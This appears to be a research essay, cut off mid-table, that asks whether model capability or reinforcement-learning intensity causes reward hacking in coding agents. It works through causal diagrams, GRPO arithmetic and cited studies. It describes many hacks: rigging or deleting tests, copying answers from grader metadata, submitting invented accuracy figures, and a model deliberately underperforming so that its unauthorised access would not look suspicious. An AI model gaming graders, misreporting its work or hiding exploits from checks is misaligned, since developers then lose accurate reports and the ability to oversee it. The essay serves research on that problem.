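# Separating model capability from reinforcement learning intensity as causes of reward hacking

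## What are reward hacking, capability and reinforcement learning intensity?

Reward hacking happens when an AI model gets a high score from its grader without doing the intended task. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a set of software tests, a list of rules, or another model. Many recent examples come from language models that write code. Newer models of this kind are better at their tasks than older ones, and their developers have trained them harder against automatic graders. When a newer model cheats more often than its predecessor, either difference could be the cause, and telling them apart depends on what exactly "capability" and "training harder" mean.

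A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program. In a repair task, its developer gives it a faulty program and a written description of the fault. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of such tasks, describes the usual way to build them. The developer finds a fault and its fix in a public project, restores the code to a point before the fix, and keeps a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The tests then run on whatever the agent leaves behind, and the result becomes the reward. The agent can pass by repairing the program, but it can also pass by editing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success signal.

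In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a smaller version of this situation. They gave models programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and told them that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but never showed them the function. A model could write its own run_tests(), and the grader would accept an answer that passed either the real tests or the model's. Deng and colleagues labelled each rollout (one complete attempt at a problem) as a hack, correct, or other. The hack rate is the share of rollouts labelled as hacks. They also recorded the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

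Deciding what counts as a hack takes judgement, and hack rates from two environments are comparable only if their labelling rules are comparable. In one environment, Deng and colleagues counted a working solution as a hack if it came with a rigged test function, such as one that would also accept a placeholder returning zero. They counted failed attempts at rigging too. In a companion environment, where the prompt displayed a few example tests, they used a much stricter rule and counted a rollout as a hack only if it passed every displayed example and failed every hidden test. They labelled a partly correct algorithm that happened to fit the examples as "other".

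*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, where the tests pass although the agent has not genuinely solved the task. Ordinary false positives occur when thin tests accept a wrong answer, whereas in a hack the agent actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet. The resulting patch may be good code, so a grader that inspects only the final program cannot detect the hack.

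### How training reinforces whatever scores well

Developers usually train a language model in four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples. In outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself, a grader scores the end results, and an update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and follow the developer's rules.

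In practice, developers add or merge stages. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, with data that includes many records of agents at work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) merges reasoning, agent work and alignment with human preferences into a single RL stage. Researchers can still study stages separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Such checkpoints are valuable because a released model reflects the combined effect of all its stages, and safety training may well have suppressed hacking that the RL produced.

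A common algorithm for the RL stage, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of rollouts, say sixteen, on the same problem, and the grader scores each one. To calculate each rollout's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the rollout's score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model's weights to raise the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative advantage.

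Deng and colleagues awarded 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either set of tests. Suppose all sixteen rollouts compile, two solve the problem honestly, one rigs the tests and thirteen fail. The three passing rollouts score 3.5, the rest score 0.5, and the average is about 1.06. Each passing rollout has an advantage of about 2.1 standard deviations, so training reinforces the rigged one as strongly as the honest ones. Now suppose a harder problem that no rollout solves honestly. Only the rigged rollout scores 3.5, and its advantage rises to about 3.9. Without it, all sixteen scores would be equal, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

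So a hack competes with honest solutions for reinforcement, and it is reinforced most where honest solutions are rare. But RL of this kind can only amplify behaviour that appears in some rollout. If the exploit takes skill to find, a weak model may never produce it, and RL then cannot reinforce it. This is one reason to expect capability and RL to be hard to separate, even in principle.

### Three things that "capability" can mean

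Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model, is the easiest measure of capability to report, but I think it is also the weakest.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token, so its size can be measured in two ways. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is smaller by both measures, with 310 billion parameters and 15 billion used per token, but Xiaomi pretrained it on more text (48 trillion tokens, compared with 30 trillion for Pro). On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Flash scored 65.7 at the end of its reinforcement learning, higher than the 58.4 Pro scored at the start of its own.

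A better measure of capability is how well a model does the work when it tries, on tests where hacking cannot raise the score. A causal claim about reward hacking needs this sense of capability, but it can be measured by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, or by pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed models of several sizes through RL and found that pass@1 kept rising with more training, while for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. RL therefore made the larger models more capable as measured by pass@1, but judged by pass@16 it mostly made them more reliable at things they could already do.

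Skill at finding exploits is distinct from skill at doing tasks honestly. In May 2026, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post from Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, described two hacks that surfaced during the RL of its coding model. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker and reverse-engineered its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Both took real engineering ability, whereas hard-coding the answers to a few displayed examples takes so little that a small model can do it. Honest skill and exploit skill presumably overlap a good deal, but how much must depend on the exploit. Neither is an inclination to cheat, since a model may be able to rig a test and still not do it.

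These distinctions break down if the benchmark used to measure capability can be hacked. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) examined SWE-bench, a widely cited benchmark of software repairs. Its evaluator relies on test results produced inside a container that the agent's patch can alter, and a single manipulation of those results passes almost all the tasks without solving them. A high score on such a benchmark could reflect either skill at repair or cheating, so a researcher who plots hack rate against the score may be comparing two measures of hacking.

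The Qwen Team's figures illustrate how large the distortion can be. When the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour during training, the rate of tasks resolved by hacking across three variants of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two rates are shares of the same tasks, as their names suggest, the headline score fell from about 69% to about 61% even though honest ability rose by 20 points. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring what they call clean accuracy, the rate of correct code without hacking, before hacking begins.

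### Measuring how hard a model has been trained

RL intensity is how hard training has optimised a model against graders. The simplest measure is the number of training steps, where one step is one update of the weights on a batch of rollouts. But batch sizes vary widely. In the default setting of Deng and colleagues, a step covers 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts. In the MiMo-V2.6 runs, a step covers 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, nearly a hundred times as many. Counting rollouts instead of steps accounts for batch size, but a ten-line answer and a 100,000-token session still count the same.

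Compute takes length into account and is what developers most often disclose, but it is an imperfect measure. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and running the grader, and points out that a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same amount of compute allows fewer updates or rollouts. Equal compute can also have different effects on different models. In one set of experiments covered in the updated text of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a large model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, against 15–35% for pretraining, so an hour on the same chip tends to contain less computation when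 a developer spends it on RL.

Runs also differ in how often they repeat the same prompts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, scaled up their runs by passing over the same training prompts several times. Deng and colleagues had 992 problems in their test-rigging environment, so a run of 239 steps with 16 problems per step would go through the full set almost four times. Each pass gives the model another chance to find a flaw in the grader. The same number of rollouts spread over new problems would train the model differently.

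All these quantities describe what went into training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence describes how far the model's behaviour moved. Give the trained model $\pi$ a prompt $x$, let it write an answer $y$, and compare the probability of that answer under $\pi$ with its probability under the starting model $\pi_0$. The average logarithm of that ratio, over answers that $\pi$ itself produces, is the divergence:

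$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the standard definition, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives for any two probability distributions. The value is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) averages this value over task inputs and uses the average as a common measure of distance across different ways of optimising a model, including changes to its weights and prompts.

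Which of two runs counts as more intense can depend on whether intensity is measured in steps or in KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model repairs the program half the time and rigs the tests half the time. Run A takes 1,000 steps at a low learning rate and ends up rigging the tests 60% of the time. Run B takes 200 steps at a high learning rate and ends up rigging them 90% of the time. If nothing else about the answers changes, the divergence for run A is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. For run B it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Run B therefore has about eighteen times the divergence of run A, despite taking a fifth as many steps.

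Different measures of RL intensity also rank real runs differently. In the test-rigging environment of Deng and colleagues, runs on a 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged about 239 steps and 13 GPU-hours each, while runs on a 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 193 steps and 49 GPU-hours (calculated from their totals). The smaller model therefore received more RL measured in steps, but only about a quarter as much measured in GPU-hours. A comparison of the two models' hack rates "at equal RL" has to specify which measure is held equal.

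KL divergence is arguably the most meaningful of these measures. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats a limit on KL divergence as a limit on optimisation pressure, and builds on an empirical law that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Under this law, as the permitted divergence $K$ grows, the true reward at first rises roughly with $\sqrt{K}$. Past some point it falls, even though training still raises the score from the imperfect grader.

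Yet the measure does not show the direction of change. If run B had ended with 90% honest repairs, its divergence would still have been 0.37. Divergence is also partly a result of hacking, because adopting a new exploit moves a model away from its starting point. And two models with different starting points have no common origin from which to measure divergence.

### Why capability and RL intensity rose together

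Published figures for RL compute are patchy, but they show it increasing. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

DeepSeek has almost certainly increased its post-training compute relative to pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, about 0.2%, for all post-training, meaning everything after pretraining. The later DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75% of its pretraining compute. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. The comparison is rough because two of the three figures include supervised fine-tuning, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude the separate models from which V3 acquired some of its reasoning.

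Some developers have scaled RL much further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports scaling RL 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and using more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Coding ability kept improving on Cursor's internal benchmark. In the MiMo-V2.6 runs, DeepSWE scores rose steadily as spending on RL increased, from 58.4 to 72.6 for Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 for Flash. These are the developers' own measurements, and Epoch AI cautions that data on RL scaling are thin and that RL has probably become considerably more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. If so, effective training has grown faster than compute.

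The training tasks changed as well. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Part of this growth happened because the models improved. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it solves in every rollout, so developers need harder problems once a model has mastered the training set. Cursor reports that its model began to get most training problems right, so the team selected and created harder ones during the run.

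Harder problems tend to be harder to grade. A test suite can check one repaired function fairly well. The Qwen Team argues that for a long project, the written specification barely constrains the implementation details, no test suite prepared in advance can cover them, and building a faithful grader remains an open problem. Richer environments also contain more that an agent can misuse. For example, a full copy of a software project may include the history that records the official fix.

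Pretraining, RL and task complexity have grown together across recent generations of models, and flaws in grading have probably grown with them. Composer 2.5 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Some of its training tasks asked the model to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a working program, so traces of the deleted code were left for the model to exploit. Cursor writes that the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model became more adept. That may be right, but Composer 2.5 started from the same open checkpoint as Composer 2 and became more adept through more training on more complex tasks, so capability, RL intensity or leakier environments could each explain the observation equally well.

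## What would it mean for capability, rather than training, to cause reward hacking?

Suppose a model rigs its tests in 12% of rollouts. If capability causes this reward hacking, a less capable version with the same RL, tasks and graders would have rigged them less often. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, calls such a what-if statement a counterfactual. The glossary usually interprets counterfactuals in terms of probability, so the less capable model might still cheat, but in fewer rollouts. Nobody can observe the same model both with and without its extra capability, so researchers have to compare different models. That comparison is only as good as their grounds for thinking that the models don't differ in any other relevant way.

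### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from A to B wherever changing A would change the expected value of B. In a diagram of reward hacking, the disputed arrow runs from capability to the hack rate. Most of the others are uncontroversial. Pretraining raises capability. RL raises it further and also affects the hack rate directly by reinforcing successful hacks. Developers give capable models harder tasks, which tend to have weaker graders and so leave more to exploit. A larger budget usually pays for more of both pretraining and RL.

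Even if capability and reward hacking had no effect on each other, more capable models would still hack more because of confounding, since RL would raise both.

Capability can also cause reward hacking through the developer's choice of tasks. If a developer responds to a stronger model by giving it tasks with graders that are easier to exploit, the extra hacks are a consequence of capability, but they depend on a human decision and would disappear if every model faced the same tasks. They should be counted when forecasting how often next year's models will cheat, but not when asking whether a capable model is more likely to cheat on a given task.

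This route also seems to create a loop, because capability influences the training tasks and training on them raises capability. Igelström and colleagues deal with loops by including a variable in the diagram once for each point in time. Capability before RL can then influence the choice of training tasks, which in turn partly determine capability after RL.

Pretraining may also affect reward hacking in ways other than by changing capability. Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but never demonstrated a hack. Reward hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents. Two models with equal coding skill could therefore hack at different rates because of what their pretraining text contained.

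### Total effects and effects at fixed capability

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the total effect of a cause as the change in outcome when an experimenter changes the cause and lets everything downstream respond. Training two copies of one pretrained model, one with a little RL and one with a lot, and comparing their hack rates would measure RL's total effect on reward hacking. That effect includes any change in hacking that comes from capability gained through the extra RL.

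The controlled direct effect holds the intermediate variable at a chosen level. Write $H(r, c)$ for the hack rate of a model with RL intensity $r$ and capability $c$, and $C(r)$ for the capability that RL intensity $r$ produces. Going from little RL ($r_0$) to much RL ($r_1$), the two quantities are:

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[H(r_1, C(r_1)) - H(r_0, C(r_0))\right]$$

$$\text{effect at fixed capability } c = \mathbb{E}\left[H(r_1, c) - H(r_0, c)\right]$$

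Direct and total effects can differ in size and even in sign. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis, so its direct effect on any given woman could be harmful while its total effect looked small or even beneficial.

RL could work the same way. Suppose a model hacks only on tasks it cannot solve honestly. Before RL, it fails 60% of tasks and hacks 5% of those, for a hack rate of 3%. After RL, it fails only 20% but hacks 15% of those, which also gives 3%, so the total effect of RL on the hack rate is zero. Yet RL would have raised the hack rate from 3% to 9% with the failure rate held at 60%, and from 1% to 3% with it held at 20%. The model's readiness to cheat on tasks it can't solve has tripled, though a developer who saw only the unchanged 3% might conclude that training had not affected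 it.

Another of Pearl's examples fits exploits that take skill. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Pearl calls the drug's effect when aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug the natural direct effect. That level is none, so the effect is zero, but the drug works if everyone gets aspirin. In the analogy, RL is the drug and the skill to carry out an exploit is the aspirin. Extra reinforcement does nothing if capability is held at its level before training, because the model never produces a successful hack to reinforce, but the same reinforcement has a large effect if capability is fixed at a higher level.

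Capability from pretraining is a rival explanation for hacking that a researcher would want to hold constant, whereas capability from RL is a mediator, one of the ways RL affects hacking. A benchmark score does not distinguish between the two, so adjusting hack rates for it removes the rival explanation but also part of RL's effect. Whether that is a mistake depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to double an RL run needs the total effect, since the run will also raise capability. If the choice is between a larger pretrained model and more RL, the developer needs to know how capability affects hacking at a fixed amount of RL.

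Comparing models of equal capability can bias the estimate of RL's effect on hacking. Capability depends on both pretraining and RL, so among models with the same score, those with more RL will tend to have had weaker pretraining. If pretraining also affects hacking in some other way, such as through documents about reward hacking, the comparison mixes that influence with the effect of RL. Igelström and colleagues call a variable with two such causes a collider, and warn that holding it fixed can introduce bias.

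Capability is also not a single treatment, because a developer can raise it with more parameters, more text, better fine-tuning or more RL. Each method might change the hack rate by a different amount, even if the benchmark score ended up the same. Igelström and colleagues list consistency as a requirement, which fails when an exposure has several versions with different effects. The estimate is then an average over the versions, which may or may not be useful. The claim that capability causes hacking is therefore incomplete until it specifies how the developer would raise capability.

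### Two cells observed, two missing

Suppose a researcher has hack rates for two models. A weak model with little RL hacks in 1% of rollouts, and a strong model with much RL hacks in 12%. The other two combinations do not exist. At least four accounts fit the observations perfectly:

| Account | Weak, little RL (observed) | Strong, little RL (missing) | Weak, much RL (missing) | Strong, much RL (observed) |
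|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only capability matters | 1% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| Only RL matters | 1% | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Hacking takes both | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| RL raises hacking, capability lowers it | 1% | 0.25% | 36% | 12% |

The capability-only and RL-only accounts predict opposite values for the missing cells. In the last account, capability reduces hacking, and the strong model cheats more than the weak one only because it has had much more RL.

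A regression makes the ambiguity precise. Let $C$ be 0 for the weak model and 1 for the strong one, let $R$ be 0 for little RL and 1 for much, and model the log-odds of the hack rate $h$:

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_R R + \beta_{CR}\, C R$$

The weak model's 1% rate has log-odds of −4.60, so $\beta_0 = -4.60$. The strong model's 12% rate has log-odds of −1.99, so $\beta_C + \beta_R + \beta_{CR} = 2.60$ after rounding, which is one equation with three unknowns. In the capability-only account, $\beta_C$ is 2.60 and the other two are zero, while the last row of the table has $\beta_R = 4$ and $\beta_C = -1.4$.

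Adding more models does not help if they all lie on the same line. Treat $C$ and $R$ as continuous, and suppose that developers always increase RL in step with capability, so that $R = a + bC$. Substituting this into the regression gives:

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = (\beta_0 + a\beta_R) + (\beta_C + b\beta_R + a\beta_{CR})\,C + b\beta_{CR}\,C^2$$

Data on a thousand such models would determine only an intercept, a slope and a curvature, which are not enough to estimate four coefficients. The curvature identifies the interaction only if capability and RL each have a linear effect on the log-odds, because a capability threshold would also produce curvature. Real models do not lie exactly on a line, but the effects are still hard to separate when capability and RL are strongly correlated. In an ordinary linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of 0.95 between them makes the variance of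 each coefficient estimate about ten times as large as it would be with uncorrelated predictors, so a researcher needs roughly ten times as many models for the same precision.

Igelström and colleagues call the missing condition positivity, which requires every level of the cause to be possible at every combination of the other variables. A combination can be missing because nobody has trained such a model or because it is impossible. A weak model with much RL is unusual but possible, while a very strong model with almost no RL may be impossible if, with current methods, only RL gets a model to that level.

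Some researchers deliberately study models that have had little RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of hacking during RL, used models from late 2024, the last generation before RL with automatically checkable rewards became standard. The paper explains that earlier RL "would introduce a confound", since it could interact with the hacking under study or mask it. The drawback is that these models are weaker than current ones.

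Filling in the missing cells would not always show how much of the hacking to attribute to capability and how much to RL. Suppose the strong model with little RL hacked 3% of the time and the weak model with much RL 4%. Capability then triples the 1% baseline, RL quadruples it, and together they multiply it by twelve, so there is no interaction when effects are measured as ratios. In percentage points, capability adds 2 and RL adds 3, which would put the strong model with much RL at 6% rather than 12%, so the interaction accounts for half of the final rate. Igelström and colleagues point out that interaction in general depends on the scale in this way.

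Epidemiologists have a method for splitting a total effect when a mediator also interacts with the cause, and *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas. If we assume that RL alone turns the weak model into the strong one, the total effect here is 11 points. Of these, 3 come from RL without any change in capability, 2 from the gain in capability without any direct effect of RL, and 6 from the two acting together. By the definitions in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, the share that goes through capability is 8 of the 11 points, or 73%, and the share that involves interaction is 6 of 11, or 55%. These shares overlap because both include the 6 points from RL and capability acting together. The effect of RL at fixed capability also varies, from 3 points for a weak model to 9 for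 a strong one, so there is no single figure here for the fraction of hacking due to RL "rather than" capability.

### How capability could raise or lower the hack rate

The disputed arrow bundles together several mechanisms, and they do not all point the same way.

A more capable model can find and carry out more exploits. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI set out to fine-tune four open models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and then test them on types they had not seen. The smallest, Qwen 3 4B, failed to find many types of hack, and the code it wrote for its attempts tended to break on unusual inputs. The group judged it not capable enough to study further. Because the fine-tuning data consisted of exploits, a lack of encouragement to hack is unlikely to explain these failures.

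A more capable model can also solve more tasks honestly, and then has less to gain from a hack. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that many of the hacks its author had seen came after the model had tried and failed to do the task in the normal way. It leaves open how often models hack tasks they could have solved. If they rarely do, honest skill should reduce hacking a great deal. Correct rollouts also compete with hacks for reinforcement during RL, which is a second reason to expect less hacking from a more capable model. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when the training problems were ordered from easy to hard than under many other orderings. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct rollouts are too scarce to compete much with hacks the model has discovered.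 That explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the arithmetic of GRPO.

Understanding a task is different from being able to do it. Some apparent hacks are misreadings, such as when a model treats the examples it is shown as the whole specification, and a model that understands what the user wanted will make fewer of them. But the same understanding extends to the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect models with more situational awareness to discover more easily that satisfying the grader is rewarded, even at fixed RL compute. Situational awareness here means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being trained or tested.

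Finally, a more capable model may be better at hiding its hacks. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding hacks lowers the measured hack rate but does not change the true rate. The diagram therefore needs to show the two rates separately, with an arrow from capability to the measured rate. If measured hack rates fall as models improve, the models may be behaving more honestly or the detector may be missing more hacks.

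The balance between these mechanisms presumably depends on the environment. Extra capability should mostly help the model do the task honestly when the exploit is trivial and the task is hard but learnable. If the task is impossible and the exploit is difficult, extra capability can only help the model with the exploit.

### How many rollouts it takes to find a hack

RL can reinforce a hack only after sampling it. Suppose that each rollout has a probability $p$ of containing a successful hack, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $N$ rollouts contains one is:

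$$P(\text{at least one hack}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a weak model produces the hack in one of every 100,000 rollouts on average ($p = 0.00001$), the chance of sampling it at least once in 10,000 rollouts is about 10%. For a stronger model that produces it in one of every 1,000 ($p = 0.001$), the chance is nearly 100%. Giving the weak model 1,000,000 rollouts also raises its chance to nearly 100%, so what looks like an effect of capability can also come from more sampling. When $p$ is small, the chance depends almost entirely on $pN$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts, so increasing $p$ a hundredfold has almost the same effect as increasing $N$ a hundredfold.

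A million rollouts is a realistic number for a training run. Reaching it takes about 40 steps at the batch size of the MiMo-V2.6 runs, and about 3,900 at Deng and colleagues' default batch size.

The formula also shows why no single statement about interaction will hold for all hacks:

| Probability of the hack per rollout | Chance of sampling it in 10,000 rollouts | In 1,000,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
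| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.00001 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.000001 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.01% | 1% |

Either more skill or more sampling is enough for the easier hacks in the top two rows, and adding the other changes nothing. Either one alone raises the chance of the rarer hacks in the bottom two rows to only 1%, while both together raise it to 63%.

Experiments give some support to this picture. Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 and found that more rollouts could make hacking start earlier, which they explain in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against judges with deliberate biases. Hacking appeared on both datasets when the judge had a self-praise or lexical bias, but not in two other settings. The paper hypothesises that the exploitable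 behaviours were rare in those settings and might take many more training steps to find, but it does not report a longer run to test this.

The formula describes only how RL discovers a hack, not what happens afterward, and it treats $p$ as fixed although training constantly changes it. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hack rate before training could take longer to reach the onset than one with a lower rate, which would be strange if only discovery mattered. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) separates discovery from persistence without any weight updates. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over between games and a hidden way to see the solution. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

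Capability alone does not determine $p$. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight models with RL in a hackable environment, and only two learned to hack. It then took models that had not learned to hack, fine-tuned them on data that included some hacks, and repeated the RL. These models began RL with hack rates near zero, but all learned to exploit the grader within 100 steps, and two had hack rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Changing the proportion of hacks in the fine-tuning data, while keeping the amount of data constant, also changed the later hacking. A few demonstrations most likely raised the probability of a hack without making the models much better programmers. A stronger model may therefore hack sooner because pretraining gave it more skill, or only because pretraining gave it more examples of cheating.

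### What researchers think drives reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues hypothesise that outcome-based RL is the primary driver of reward-seeking, in which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking does not require reward-seeking because, as they note, a model could learn one narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without tracking its grader in general. They argue that tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function, so continued RL should tend to produce it. Reward-seeking did trend upwards across the o3 checkpoints they measured.

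On the diagram, an upward trend during an RL run is mainly evidence about the total effect of RL, because the run also made the model more capable. Højmark and colleagues expect situational awareness to matter even at fixed RL compute, so their view allows for an arrow from capability to reward hacking. Calling one cause "primary" means comparing the sizes of the effects, and that comparison may have no single answer where the causes interact.

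The forum post *We need to RL less* makes the stronger claim that developers apply so much optimisation pressure to programming that a model's other values give way to an obsession with completing the task, which in practice means getting a good score from the grader. It also quotes a conjecture that a smaller model, put under the RL pressure that made Anthropic's Claude Fable so capable, would be "straining more". The conjecture predicts that the missing combination, a weak model with heavy RL, should behave worst of all, but neither it nor the post provides a measurement of that combination.

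Any claim about RL in general also has to account for differences between kinds of RL. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took two models, one trained beforehand to follow assigned rules and the other to follow rules grounded in values, and gave each either standard coding RL or RL that rewarded hacks. On a coding benchmark whose tests conflict with the task, the first model hacked in 0.5% of cases after standard RL and 52% after RL that rewarded hacks. The second hacked in 6.4% and 13% of cases, respectively. On another benchmark of the same kind, both models hacked less after standard RL than before any RL. In this experiment, the direct effect of RL on hacking depended heavily on what the grader rewarded, and a measure of RL intensity alone would not have shown this.

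*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes crossing a capability threshold as one cause of reward hacking and increased RL as another. Many of the hacks it describes, such as replacing the opposing chess engine with a dummy version, would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to attempt them. On this account, the rate of difficult hacks should jump when models cross the threshold, but the effect of further capability is an open question. EleutherAI's experience with its smallest model is consistent with such a threshold.

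A threshold makes capability necessary for a particular hack, but not sufficient. It matters little for easy hacks, such as hard-coding the answers to displayed tests. A model could cross the threshold through pretraining or RL. If it did so through RL, the resulting hacks are part of RL's total effect, so they fit the RL hypothesis too. The two views differ only about a model that crosses the threshold through pretraining and then receives little RL. An RL-only account predicts that such a model will rarely hack, whereas the threshold view allows it to hack but does not predict that it will.

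The main support for the idea that honest competence protects against hacking comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents were given a specification and a set of visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combinations that the specification already requires to work. The hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Stronger models, as measured by the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at inferring the intent of the specification and rely less on brittle shortcuts.

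That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to one minus the hidden pass rate. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore nearly the same as finding that they pass more hidden tests, which we would expect of stronger models. Some of the failures were plainly hacks, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table. Others may have come from agents that built each feature without cheating but could not make the features work together. The gap counts both kinds of failure, and the second would become less common as capability increased even if deliberate cheating did not. The models also differ in how much RL they received, so the trend, like the comparison between the two observed cells, does not separate capability from RL.

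Even if greater capability does protect against hacking, developers may offset that protection by assigning larger tasks. In the same benchmark, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. A developer who gives a better model programs ten times as long could see as much hacking as before, or more, even though the model was less likely to hack any given task.

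## What can comparisons between released models show?

The cheapest way to look for an effect of capability is to give many released models the same hackable tasks and count the exploits. Researchers don't have to train anything, and they can include the strongest commercial models. But they can't control how each model was trained, and most developers publish little about how much RL a model received or on which tasks.

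### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on data-processing jobs, giving them a command line and a Python interpreter. The jobs belong to four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which a model attempts separately or in chains where later steps need files from earlier ones. Every step has an honest solution. Thaman reports planting no weaknesses, but the baseline setup leaves grading scripts and metadata where the model can read them, as is common practice.

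In one task, the model must extract a list of identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the identifiers in a file of grader metadata and copied them out in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that the script never loads the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

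A fixed set of rules searches the log of each run for such events, while a hidden grader separately scores whether the output is correct. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
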